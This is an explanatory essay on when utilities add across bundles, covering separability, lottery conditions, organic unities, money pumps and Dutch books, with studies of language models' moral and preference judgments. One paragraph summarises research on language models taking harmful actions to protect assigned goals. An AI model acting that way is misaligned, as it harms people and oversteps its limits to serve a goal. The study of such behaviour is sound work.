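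Ordinary diminishing returns can cause the same problem. Suppose the utility of n scoops is the square root of n. One scoop is worth 1 and two are worth 1.41, so each pair term is −0.59. For three scoops, a model with only single-scoop and pair terms predicts 1.24, but the true utility is 1.73. For ten scoops, it predicts −16.4 instead of 3.16, because it subtracts 0.59 for each of the 45 pairs. Pair terms measured on small combinations can therefore be useless for large ones.

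We can extend the test with coin tosses to find out whether three flavours need a triple term. One lottery gives an equal chance of all three flavours together, vanilla alone, chocolate alone or mint alone. The other gives an equal chance of vanilla and chocolate, vanilla and mint, chocolate and mint, or nothing. In both lotteries, each flavour comes up half the time and each pair comes up together a quarter of the time, so someone whose utility function has no triple term is indifferent between them. The person who likes mint prefers the second lottery, which has an average utility of 6.75, to the first, which has an average of 6.25.

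Even when stopping at pairs is justified, measurement errors can ruin the predictions. Suppose we measure the utility of every single flavour and every pair, each with an independent error of about one point. If having none has zero utility, we predict the utility of all 20 flavours by adding up the 190 pair utilities and subtracting 18 times each single utility. The typical error in the result is about 82 points, compared with 4.5 points if we could just add up the single utilities. Asking about combinations of many sizes and fitting the 210 single and pair utilities to all the answers at once is better, much as Kaarel suggested with regression.

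## Which preferences make utilities add up?

If a person's preferences about some parts of a bundle don't depend on the other parts, we can usually give each part a utility so that the totals rank the bundles correctly when outcomes are certain. The totals can rank lotteries correctly only if the person also doesn't mind whether good parts come in the same bundle or in different ones.

### Sure outcomes

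*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of a person looking for a flat who cares only about size, location and rent. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two flats that differ in one attribute never depends on the attributes they share. A person who would rather pay £400 than £500 for one flat must then prefer the lower rent for any other flat too. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, points out that preferences over gloves are not separable in this way, because someone who has one glove would rather add the one that completes the pair, whether that is the left or the right.

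Strong separability extends the requirement to flats that differ in several attributes. Suppose a person prefers a 50 m² central flat to a 40 m² flat at the beach when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. This breaks strong separability without necessarily breaking weak separability, because the flats in each comparison differ in two attributes. No sum of separate utilities for size, location and rent can match these choices, because equal rents add the same amount to both flats' totals.

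*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1960) gives conditions under which strong separability is also sufficient for utilities to add. At least three attributes must matter to the person, the attributes must vary without gaps, and the preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. The utilities are then fixed except for the choice of a common unit and a zero point for each attribute.

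With only two attributes, strong separability is the same as weak separability, and it doesn't guarantee that utilities add. Suppose a person always wants more of both vanilla and chocolate ice cream. They are indifferent between one scoop of vanilla and one of chocolate, and between two scoops of vanilla and two of chocolate. If utilities add, the second scoop of vanilla is worth as much as the second scoop of chocolate, so the person must also be indifferent between two scoops of vanilla with one of chocolate and one of vanilla with two of chocolate. Someone who prefers the cone with more vanilla, perhaps because too much chocolate hides the vanilla, has separable preferences that no sum of utilities can represent.

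The condition that rules this out is double cancellation. If (A₁, B₁) is at least as good as (A₂, B₂), and (A₂, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₁), then (A₁, B₃) must be at least as good as (A₃, B₂). We get this by adding the two inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has A₂ instead of A₁ in the conclusion, which doesn't follow.)

A third attribute makes the extra condition unnecessary. Suppose the person also cares about money, their preferences are strongly separable, and the first scoop of vanilla is worth $2 to them. The first scoop of chocolate must also be worth $2, since they are indifferent between one scoop of vanilla and one scoop of chocolate. One vanilla with two chocolate is then as good as two chocolate and $2. That is as good as two vanilla and $2, which is as good as two vanilla with one chocolate. So if the person prefers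 one of these two cones to the other, their preferences are not strongly separable.

The argument needs some sum of money to be exactly as good as a scoop. In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved a theorem for two attributes that assumes this directly. They relied on solvability, whereas Debreu relied on continuity, as Fishburn explains in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970). Solvability means that a change in one attribute can always be offset exactly by a change in another. If there are only a few possible bundles, there may be no exact offsets, and we also have to check longer chains of comparisons.

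The proofs also show how to find the numbers without lotteries. Suppose a person ranks bundles of two goods by the product of the amounts, xy. For both goods, we give an amount of 1 the number 0 and an amount of 4 the number 1. The person is indifferent between (4, 1) and (2, 2), so the numbers for the two amounts of 2 must add up to 1, and each is ½. They are also indifferent between (8, 1) and (4, 2), so the number for an amount of 8 is 1½. These numbers are the base-4 logarithms of the amounts, so adding them ranks bundles in the same order as multiplying the amounts.

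Asking how pleased the person would be to hear about each part is the wrong way to find the numbers. News of a 200 m² flat may be unwelcome because it suggests a high rent, even if the person always prefers more space at the same rent and location. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore distinguishes the utility of such news from the subvalue of the size, which is what the size adds when everything else stays the same. Kirchner's elementary outcomes would need the same distinction, because a person asked about one outcome has to guess the rest.

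### Three agents who agree about every sure thing

The ordinalists thought that utilities were arbitrary apart from their order. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests in reply that rational preferences should be separable and that an adequate utility function should be additive. Only the unit and the zero point would then be arbitrary. But a utility function chosen this way can be the wrong one for lotteries.

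Three agents have the VNM utility functions log x + log y, xy and −1/(xy). All three increase with the product xy, so the agents rank every pair of sure bundles the same way. We offer each agent a choice between two tosses of a fair coin. The first yields (1, 1) or (4, 4), and the second yields (1, 4) or (4, 1).

| Utility function | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 4) or (4, 1) | Average of first toss | Average of second toss |
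|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log x + log y | 0 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| xy | 1 | 16 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |
| −1/(xy) | −1 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.25 |

The first agent is indifferent between the two tosses, the second agent chooses the first toss, and the third agent chooses the second toss. Only the first agent has additive VNM utilities, although the sum log x + log y describes all three agents' choices between sure bundles.

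The agents differ in their attitudes to risk in the total, s. The second agent's utility is eˢ, which gets steeper as s grows, so that agent likes to gamble on the total. The third agent's utility is −e⁻ˢ, which flattens out, so that agent prefers a middling total for certain. In general, if a sum describes a person's choices between sure bundles and the attributes vary continuously, the person's VNM utilities add only when VNM utility is a straight-line function of that sum.

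### Only the separate odds matter

Fishburn published a condition in 1965 that guarantees additive VNM utilities. The person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same odds for each attribute taken separately. In the example, both tosses give an even chance of 1 or 4 for each good, so the condition requires the person to be indifferent between them.

With two attributes, this is the earlier test with two coin tosses, where indifference means the interaction term is zero. Fishburn handles more attributes by repeating this step, one attribute at a time. So if every combination of attributes is possible, we only need to test coin tosses between two bundles.

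Testing preferences between coin tosses isn't enough to show that utilities add when some combinations are missing. Suppose a restaurant offers fish, meat and mushrooms as both starters and main courses, but never the same food twice in one meal. No two different coin tosses between the six possible meals give the same odds for each course, so a diner passes the coin-toss test whatever their preferences. But one lottery can give equal chances of fish then meat, meat then mushrooms, or mushrooms then fish, and another can give equal chances of the same three meals with the courses swapped. Both lotteries give every food a one-third chance in each course, so additive utilities require the diner to be indifferent between them.

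Fishburn also proved a version for overlapping groups of attributes. With it, we can work out when it is enough to stop at pairs of flavours, as we wanted to do in the previous section. Utility is a sum of terms for pairs if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same odds for every pair.

Fishburn doubted that people satisfy the basic condition when the attributes are similar. His example is a choice between two gambles on a person's income over two years. One gives an even chance of $5,000 in each year or $100,000 in each year. The other gives an even chance of $5,000 in the first year and $100,000 in the second, or the reverse. He suspected that many people would prefer the second gamble, although the odds for each year are the same in both gambles.

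Economists call this preference correlation aversion, because the person dislikes it when good results on the two attributes coincide. Ordinary caution about money could explain it in Fishburn's example, as with the two $100 notes, because people who can save and borrow are sure of $105,000 if they take the second gamble. Fishburn thought the condition more reasonable for attributes of different kinds, but even these can interact. For example, someone who needs good health to enjoy spending money has a reason to want health and wealth together.

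### Allowing one kind of interaction

In their 1976 textbook, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa develop a weaker condition, which requires that a person's preferences between lotteries over one attribute not depend on the level at which the other is fixed. This extends separability to lotteries without requiring indifference to correlation.

Suppose the condition holds for both attributes. VNM utilities are fixed except for their zero point and unit, so changing y can only shift and stretch the utility of x, and the reverse is also true. Let u₁(x) be the utility of x with y at its baseline level, let u₂(y) be the utility of y with x at its baseline level, and set the utility of the baseline bundle at zero. Then

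u(x, y) = a(y)u₁(x) + u₂(y) = u₁(x) + c(x)u₂(y)

for some functions a and c. Rearranging shows that (a(y) − 1)/u₂(y) equals (c(x) − 1)/u₁(x) whenever neither utility is zero. One side depends only on y and the other only on x, so both must equal some constant k. This gives

u(x, y) = u₁(x) + u₂(y) + k u₁(x)u₂(y).

If k is zero, the utilities add. If not, multiplying by k and adding 1 turns the formula into a product:

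1 + ku = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂).

All three agents in the example fit this formula. With (1, 1) as the baseline, k is 0 for the first agent, 1 for the second and −1 for the third.

If a person values vanilla at 6, chocolate at 5 and both at 8, k is (8 − 6 − 5)/(6 × 5) = −0.1. If two scoops of vanilla are worth 9, the formula predicts that adding a scoop of chocolate will give 9 + 5 − 0.1 × 9 × 5 = 9.5. We only need to measure one combination of the two flavours to predict all the others.

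The formula extends to any number of attributes if preferences between lotteries over any group of attributes don't depend on the other attributes. For 20 flavours, we would need 21 numbers, one more than for simple addition. But the same k must apply to every pair, so the formula can't describe the person in the previous section, for whom vanilla and chocolate are worth less together than apart, while chocolate and mint are worth more. The first pair requires a negative k and the second a positive one.

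Even with two attributes, the condition can fail when preferences between sure bundles are additive. Weirich notes that the number of bananas someone has can change their preferences between gambles on apples, even if they always prefer more apples. Suppose utility is the square root of the total number of apples and bananas. With no bananas, a coin toss between four apples and none is as good as one apple for certain. With 12 bananas, the same toss is as good as about 1.9 apples for certain.

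### Tests with people and language models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested whether ten language models judge a person by adding up their good and bad acts. They first asked each model which of two people was morally better, describing each person by a single act. From these choices they calculated an Elo rating for each of 229 acts. They then asked the same question about 160 people described by two acts each, and compared each person's rating with the sum of the two acts' ratings.

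The sums explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people with two acts. But the models preferred a person who had done something heroic and a minor wrong to one who had done two small good deeds, although the sums were nearly the same. A heroic act might be running into a burning building to save a stranger, and a small good deed might be returning a lost wallet. All ten models showed this preference, but it was small. It averaged 35 Elo points, which on the usual Elo formula corresponds to choosing the heroic person about 55% of the time.

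The method used to calculate ratings from choices can distort them, so Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated judges that added utilities. A one-point increase in the sum should have raised these judges' ratings by one point, and the method estimated an increase of 0.97. For the language models, the average increase was 0.86, or 0.89 after correcting for the method's distortion. The preference for heroic acts also remained when the researchers allowed the rating to be a curved function of the sum.

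These checks show that the ratings of single acts don't add, but other numbers for the same acts might. Giving heroic and terrible acts more extreme numbers, for example, could account for the preference while keeping the sum. To rule out every sum, we would have to find a violation of separability or double cancellation. Separability would fail if, for instance, replacing one act with another improved a person's ranking when their other act was good but worsened it when their other act was bad.

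People were less consistent than the models. Zhang and colleagues asked 25 participants to compare five pairs in which a heroic act and a minor wrong competed with two small good deeds. The participants agreed with the models in 62% of their choices (95% confidence interval 49% to 76%), so they may have had no overall preference. Older experiments give a clearer reason to doubt that utilities add. According to Zhang and colleagues, Riskey and Birnbaum found in 1974 that people judge a person mainly by their worst deed, and that good deeds only partly make up for it.

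Some psychologists think people average the values of a bundle's parts instead of adding them. Bundles with the same number of parts can't distinguish the two theories, because the average of two values is always half their sum. Adding a third act can. If someone has saved two strangers from fires, also returning a lost wallet raises the sum but lowers the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish adding from averaging, because every person in it had two acts.

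*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tests whether utilities add when a language model must choose between protecting a goal and avoiding a harm. For 14 goals and 18 harms, it measures how strongly the model leans towards protecting the goal despite the harm. It then predicts this from the goal's value minus the harm's, each measured separately. The formula reproduced the overall pattern but only part of the variation between individual combinations. Most of the remaining variation was also additive. Particular goals and harms counted for more or less than their separate values predicted, so the errors came more from the measured values than from adding them.

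Language models also have to combine preferences when they reason about another person's choices. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to compare bundles given only a person's ranking of the single items. Suppose one bundle contains the person's first and fifth choices, and the other contains their second and third. The ranking doesn't settle which bundle is better, so the correct response is to say so. When models chose a bundle anyway, they picked the one with the highest-ranked item at least 80% of the time in every condition. Only a Claude 4.5 model sometimes added up the ranks instead.

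Even choosing a bundle by its highest-ranked item alone can be described as adding values. If the five items are worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first bundle is worth 17 and the second 12. Each item is worth more than all the lower ones together, so the bundle with the best item always has the larger total. The models' error was to use such numbers when they had no basis in the ranking.

None of this shows whether VNM utilities add. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons involve no lotteries, so the three agents who rank sure bundles alike would all give the same answers. Mazeika and colleagues gave language models lotteries, and their method could test whether VNM utilities add by using pairs of coin tosses over combined outcomes.

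### Can a whole be worth more than its parts?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about value itself. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives his example of someone being conscious of a beautiful object. Moore thought this has great value, although the consciousness and the object each have little or none on their own.

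W. D. Ross gave a sharper example. He thought it better for a good person to be happy and a bad person unhappy than the other way round. Both situations contain one good person, one bad person, one happy person and one unhappy person, so they would be equally valuable if goodness and happiness each added a fixed amount. The example has the same structure as the two coin tosses, with the two people in place of heads and tails.

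Moore thinks that a part always has the same value in itself, and that only its contribution to the whole varies. Jonathan Dancy goes further and thinks that the part's own value can also change, even from good to bad.

Shelly Kagan criticised a related assumption in moral arguments and called it the additive fallacy. Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one feature. If the cases seem equally good or bad, they conclude that the feature never matters in itself. That conclusion follows only if each feature contributes a fixed amount. If the features' effects multiply, a feature can make no difference in one case and a large difference in another, as a hearing aid is useless in silence but valuable at a concert. Taking logarithms won't turn such products into sums if a factor can be zero.

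Schwarz replies in *Is value additive?* that apparent counterexamples leave out something that matters. He likes cycling and music, but he doesn't like listening to music while cycling, because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing and can't focus on both at once. Similarly, Kant reportedly held that happiness is good when it goes with virtue but not when it goes with vice. Schwarz says this case involves a third value, people getting what they deserve. The same reply would cover Ross's example.

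On this view, only the things that matter for their own sake have to add up. Some restriction like this is necessary because counting every part would count the same value several times. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a whole consists of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, which sum to 60. But the three pairs of these goods are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, so including them would raise the total to 180.

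The same mistake can change a decision. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a central flat scores −2 and a suburban flat scores 0 when the person counts location, size and rent. If the person also counts the shorter commute and getting up later, the central flat scores 0 and the suburban flat −2. But the last two are just reasons for liking the location, which the person has already counted.

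Philosophers disagree about how to identify the basic values. Michael Zimmerman suggests that a state has basic value if it has value but none of its smaller parts does. Fred Feldman requires, among other things, that no organic unity can defeat a basic value, which comes close to making additivity true by definition. In *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, Perrine (2023) criticises both accounts and proposes another.

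### Does redescribing the parts make additivity trivial?

Schwarz concedes that his view fits any assignment of value to complete outcomes. If nothing else works, we can treat the complete outcome as a single thing that matters, which leaves no separate values to add. He therefore presents additivity as a "regulative structural constraint" on how we should think about value. If our values don't add up, we should look for something we have overlooked.

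Redescription is trivial if the new part is only a label for the combination. If focus just means "not cycling and listening to music at once", adding it makes the sum correct but predicts nothing new, as with the third coordinate in the vectors for vanilla and chocolate. If we can measure focus separately, we can test the explanation. We would then expect Schwarz to enjoy music on an exercise bike if he can concentrate on both, and to dislike other combinations that distract him. A new part is worth adding if it explains several combinations at once.

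A reader raised a different problem for parts such as getting what one deserves. The theorems require that we can match any intermediate value by changing one part. Suppose the happiness of deserving people always matters more than the happiness of undeserving people. The possible values of this part may then form two groups with a gap between them, and no change in happiness will produce a value inside the gap. Schwarz replied that further possible outcomes might fill such gaps, but he agreed that the problem needed more thought.

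Weirich avoids triviality in another way, by treating utility as the strength of a rational person's desire. On this view, numbers that represent the person's preferences can add even if the strengths of the person's desires don't. Similarly, the chance that two independent events both happen is the product of their chances, not the sum, even though the logarithms of the chances add and give the same ranking.

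Weirich also distinguishes additivity from compositionality, a weaker condition under which the utility of a whole depends only on the utilities of its parts. We can then swap a part for another of equal utility without changing the utility of the whole, but a better part may not improve the whole. For example, more wealth may improve the life of someone with good security but worsen the life of someone with poor security by attracting kidnappers. The utility of wealth and security together could still be a function of their separate utilities, but not their sum.

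Weirich argues that utilities add for the things a person wants for their own sake, because the reasons for wanting them are independent. If health matters more to someone than wisdom, it should matter more regardless of which of their other desires are satisfied. This is a good argument for separability but a weaker one for adding strengths of desire, since the agent who multiplies x and y also has separable preferences.

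The same gap affects Schwarz's defence, which rests on separability. Suppose someone cares only about being rich and being famous, and wants each whether or not they have the other. They may still prefer having exactly one for certain to an even chance of both or neither. Schwarz could assign numbers to wealth and fame whose sums rank the four possible lives correctly, but those sums would not be the person's VNM utilities. Adding "having at least one of the two" as a third value would make the VNM utilities add up, but we would then have to ask whether the person cares about that for its own sake or is just cautious.

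## What follows for money pumps and other coherence arguments?

According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will harm itself by its own standards. The best known is the money pump, which Fred faced with his three lunches. The ice cream eater, who prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla, is just as vulnerable to it. If they have vanilla, they will pay a trader one cent to swap it for mint, another to swap that for chocolate, and a third to get the vanilla back, after which the trader can repeat the cycle.

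Someone with a consistent utility function can't lose money this way. They accept a swap only if it raises their utility after counting the price, so no series of swaps can leave them with less utility than they started with.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces the first published example of a money pump to 1955 and retells it. A new professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, but could instead be an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. Like Tversky's employer, the professor ignores small differences in salary, choosing by rank when salaries differ by $500 and by salary when they differ by $1,000. The dean charges $20 for each swap, from full to assistant, then to associate, then back to full, and collects $60.

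### What the pump assumes

The pump works only if the person will pay something for a flavour they prefer. This is a weak assumption, and Gustafsson notes that if even the smallest coin is too much, the trader can instead charge a small chance of losing one. The person's preferences must also stay the same throughout the trades.

A stronger assumption is that the person treats each offer as if it were the last. If the trader knows what is coming and the person doesn't, the loss may show only that the person was badly informed. Gustafsson therefore requires that the person know all the offers in advance. He credits Frederic Schick with the objection that such a person can avoid the loss.

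The person can reason backward from the last offer. Once they have chocolate, they will pay a cent for vanilla. At the second offer, they are therefore choosing between keeping the mint, having paid one cent, and ending up with vanilla, having paid three. They prefer the mint, so they will refuse. Knowing they will refuse the second offer, they accept the first and keep the mint. They have paid one cent for a flavour they like better than the one they had, which is not a loss by their own preferences.

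### A pump for people who look ahead

Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a persistent trader can exploit even a person who looks ahead. In the version that *Money-Pump Arguments* describes, the trader repeats offers that the person has refused.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that this reasoning requires too much of the person. To work backwards from the last offer, the person has to trust themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice, but someone who has just made one mistake has some reason to expect another.

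The Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids this problem. The person starts with vanilla, and the trader announces three offers:

| Offer | If the person accepts | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They keep the vanilla, pay one cent, and trading ends | They get offer 2 |
| 2 | They swap the vanilla for chocolate, and trading ends | They get offer 3 |
| 3 | They swap the vanilla for mint, and trading ends | They keep the vanilla for free |

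Suppose a rational person could reach the third offer. They would take the mint, because they prefer it to vanilla. But they would have foreseen this at the second offer and taken the chocolate, because they prefer it to mint. So a rational person never reaches the third offer, and one who reached the second would take the chocolate. A rational person foresees this at the first offer and pays the cent, because they prefer vanilla to chocolate even at that price. They pay for the vanilla although they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

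The same pump works against Baumann's objection that a rational person would see what was happening and refuse to trade. Suppose Fred has the pizza, and the trader offers to let him keep it for a cent, then offers the saltimbocca, then the spaghetti. Fred can foresee that if he refuses to pay the cent, he will take the saltimbocca, which he likes less than the pizza. So he pays, even though he sees exactly what is happening. With enough extra offers, the trader can raise the bill to over a million dollars, provided that each small payment leaves Fred's preferences among the dishes unchanged.

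Fred could still keep his pizza without paying if he decided at the start to refuse all three offers and stuck to that plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers six versions of this defence, known as resolute choice, and rejects them all. At the third offer, Fred prefers the spaghetti to the pizza, so sticking to the plan means choosing what he likes less. If the plan changes his preferences so that he wants the pizza, he escapes because his preferences no longer form a loop. He might instead care about keeping to plans, or about not being the victim of a money pump. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about either for its own sake, because by then the earlier offers are in the past.

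This last reply is the most doubtful step, because it depends on the principle that only what the person can still reach should affect their choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions whether such unrealistic assumptions can support a rule of rationality, and many people do care about keeping to their plans. Gustafsson acknowledges that the principle restricts what a rational person may care about, which a purely formal theory would not do. Even so, resolute choice only partly defends loops, because if Fred keeps the pizza whenever he has planned to, his preference for spaghetti over pizza no longer determines what he does.

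### Accepting each trade and refusing the set

Schick also objected in 1986 that a person may accept each of several trades on its own and still refuse them as a set. The money pump seems to assume that the value of a set of trades is the sum of the values of the individual trades, which we can call the package principle.

Suppose each swap of ice cream is worth five cents to the person, or four cents after the one-cent price. By the package principle, all three swaps together are worth 12 cents. But the three swaps leave the person with the original vanilla and three cents poorer, so anyone who considers them as a set will value them at minus three cents and refuse. A person whose preferences loop can't sensibly follow the package principle, because the strengths of preference around the loop add up to more than zero even though going all the way around changes nothing.

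This is a good objection to a trader who offers all three swaps in one contract. It is weaker when the offers come one at a time, because someone already holding chocolate can no longer refuse the whole set. It has even less force against the Upfront Money Pump, in which nobody adds up the values of trades. The person makes at most one swap and compares only final results, such as chocolate and vanilla minus a cent. That pump assumes that the past doesn't matter, but it doesn't assume the package principle.

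Dutch book arguments depend on the principle much more heavily. They defend the laws of probability using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose someone gives team A a 30% chance of winning a league, team B a 30% chance, and "A or B" a 50% chance. These beliefs break the rule that the chances of incompatible events add. If each bet pays $1, the person will buy bets on A and on B for 30 cents each, and sell a bet on "A or B" for 50 cents. The payoffs cancel out whoever wins, so the person loses ten cents.

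Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, separates two claims in this argument:

value of the bet on A + value of the bet on B = value of both bets together = value of the bet on "A or B".

The second equality follows from consistency, because the two sides pay the same in every case. The first is the package principle. Our bettor could value each bet at 30 cents and the pair at 50 cents. They would be consistent about the pair and would refuse to pay 60 cents for it.

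Ordinary people break the package principle for good reasons. In one of Armendt's examples, someone has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a cab for $6. They will bet $1 to win $6 on a die landing on 6, since they still have the bus fare if they lose. They will also accept the same bet on a 5 by itself. But they won't accept both bets together, because if both lose they have to walk.

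We can describe this person with a VNM utility function that assigns 0 to the bus, 1 to the cab and −2 to walking, ignoring the spare dollar. Each bet alone is worth 1/6, because it gives a one-in-six chance of the cab and otherwise the bus. Both together are worth 1/3 − 4/3 = −1, because they give a one-in-three chance of the cab and otherwise a walk. The person's beliefs about the die obey the laws of probability and their preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, yet the values of the two bets don't add.

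A common reply is to make the bets pay in utility instead of money. The values of bets then add for anyone who maximises average utility, but only because we chose prizes whose utilities add. If someone values vanilla at 6, chocolate at 5 and both at 8, chocolate is worth only 2 to them once they have vanilla. A bet that always pays 5 units of utility would therefore need a better prize than chocolate whenever another bet has already paid out vanilla. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that even if utilities are additive, a commitment to a sure loss isn't necessarily irrational.

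Armendt has two better replies. The first is that the loss only illustrates a fault the bettor already has. Someone who gives two values to the same thing is inconsistent, even if no bookmaker ever exploits them. This answers the complaint that bookmakers are rare, but it still needs the package principle to show that the bettor has given the same thing two values.

His other reply addresses that gap. The natural reason for valuing two bets at less than the sum of their separate values is that losing both would be especially bad. But losing one bet at double the stake would be just as bad, so a person with this reason should also reject the assumption that their odds stay the same when the stakes double. Armendt thinks we should accept this assumption because what we believe doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If he is right, the bus passenger refuses because they need the fare, not because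 of their beliefs about the die. The betting example is then a reasonable model of belief as long as we exclude such needs. He admits that this isn't a proof. It also doesn't cover people who value the pair at more than the sum, such as someone who pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones with the same coverage.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person with faulty beliefs is certain to gain if the bookmaker reverses every bet. Similarly, a foolish trader could pay the ice cream eater six cents for each swap in the opposite direction, leaving the eater with vanilla and 18 cents. This isn't a reason to have looping preferences, because someone with consistent preferences would also accept the whole series of swaps as free money.

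### How much can a local loop cost?

If a loop stays within a small group of options, a trader can take only a little in each round. Suppose three options are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2 to a person who can't tell two options apart unless their values differ by more than 1. The person will freely swap options they can't tell apart, but will pay for a swap only if the gain is still noticeable after subtracting the price.

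The trader first swaps the person's 1.2 option for the 0.6 option, then swaps the 0.6 option for the 0 option. The person notices neither loss. The trader then offers to sell back the 1.2 option at a price p. The person agrees if 1.2 − p is greater than 1, so the trader can charge anything less than 0.2, and no trader can take more than that from this person in one round.

If a group's best and worst options differ by R and the threshold is t, the trader can charge any price below R − t for returning the person from the worst to the best. If R is no greater than t, the person never notices a difference and the trader gets nothing. If R is 3t, the person can lose almost 2t per round, but the trader needs more options in between, because each free step down must be too small to notice.

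The bound depends on how the person treats prices. If they decide which option is better and only then consider whether it is worth the money, they might pay up to 1.2 to get back to the top. If they ignore small payments as well as small differences between options, the trader doesn't need a loop and can ask for 0.9 again and again in return for nothing.

The number of rounds also has no limit. A person who loses 0.19 per round loses 19 after a hundred rounds, about 16 times the difference between the best option and the worst. The loss from a local loop is therefore small if the person soon notices the loop, or if few traders can offer everything in the group, but it can be ruinous for a system that trades automatically.

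A loop that spans a whole ranking is more dangerous, even in a single round. Suppose ten options are worth $0 to $9, and someone prefers each option to the one below it but also prefers the worst to the best. They would pay to exchange the best for the worst, then pay a total of up to nearly $9 to trade back up to the best.

*Money-Pump Arguments* treats such costs as irrelevant to whether looped preferences are rational. On Gustafsson's view, a person's rationality can't depend on whether they meet an exploiter, so a possible pump is enough to show that looped preferences are irrational. The size of the loss matters only for deciding whether removing a loop is worth the effort.

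### Which preference has to change?

A money pump shows at most that something in a person's preferences has to change. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a person whose preferences among three pizza toppings form a loop. He notes that the toppings have at least six consistent orderings, any of which would stop the person from paying to trade back to the topping they started with.

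Some of the six orderings are closer than others to what the person prefers. For our ice cream eater, three are Slater orders, which reverse only one preference, and the other three reverse two. All six stop the pump equally well, and so does being indifferent between all three flavours. We therefore need a reason other than stopping the pump to keep as many preferences as possible, or to average them.

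Every way of repairing a preference loop also has a drawback that the money pump argument leaves out. *A fungibility theorem*, a post about combining conflicting values, points out that if a person's preferences form a loop, any utility function they adopt will sometimes recommend an option they like less than another available one.

The person may not have a reason to change. By their own preferences, they end the pump three cents worse off, but each of the three swaps was also an improvement worth more than the cent it cost. To treat the loss as the true result, we have to assume that they should judge the series by where it ends, and someone who stands by every preference in the loop may not accept that.

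Gustafsson would reply that the person prefers vanilla to vanilla minus a cent, and that the loop gives no reason to doubt this preference. That is a good reason to call the outcome a loss, but it doesn't show that avoiding the loss is worth giving up a preference between flavours. If swapping mint for chocolate is worth five dollars to someone, they might sensibly keep that preference and accept losing a few cents now and then.

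The case for people changing their preferences is much stronger when they want those preferences to be consistent, as nearly all of Tversky's participants did. The money pump shows them a conflict they would want to resolve even if nobody ever charged them for it.

### Coherence does not make utilities add

A coherent agent can have utilities that don't add across bundles. Suppose the person who values vanilla at 6, chocolate at 5, both at 8 and neither at 0 would pay those amounts in dollars. If they start with neither flavour, they will pay up to $6 for vanilla and then up to $2 for chocolate. If they buy chocolate first, they will pay up to $5 for it and then up to $3 for vanilla. The total is $8 in either order, and they would ask at least $8 to give up both. No series of trades can leave them with the flavours they started with but less money.

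The same person would be easy to exploit if they followed the package principle. They would buy vanilla for $6 and chocolate for $5, paying $11 for a pair worth $8 to them. The trader could then buy the pair back for $8 and repeat the trade. The person would lose $3 each round, which is the size of the interaction term.

The reverse happens when things are worth more together. Suppose someone values a pair of shoes at $50 but each shoe at nothing, because one shoe alone is useless. If they add these values, they will give away both shoes and then pay $50 to get the pair back. So coherence doesn't require utilities to add, and an agent can lose money by adding them when they don't.

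Coherence arguments do support a kind of additivity for lotteries, where the VNM theorem requires it. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate the independence axiom, as do those in the Allais paradox.

Suppose this person has a ticket that gives them a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, so their overall chance of winning the $3 million is one in three. Otherwise they get nothing. If they reach the coin toss, a trader will let them swap it for $1 million, and they know they will accept. The ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. So they pay the trader now for the same ticket without the later offer,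 although they could have kept the original for free by planning to refuse the swap.

When the person reaches the coin toss, they no longer face the chance of winning nothing at the first stage. In Gustafsson's view, that chance should no longer affect what they choose. This reasoning doesn't apply to bundles, because the person gets all the parts together.

### When does a weighted sum follow?

Some theorems do yield sums, but over things other than the parts of a bundle. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose own preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, as do those of each member. He also assumed a Pareto condition, that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

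To see why, note that by the Pareto condition, the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. Call this relationship F. Suppose an option gives Alice and Bob the utilities a, and another gives them the utilities b, where a and b are each a pair of numbers. A coin toss between the options gives each member the average of their two utilities. It also gives the group the average of its two utilities, so

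F((a + b)/2) = (F(a) + F(b))/2.

The same holds for any other odds. A function that turns averages into averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

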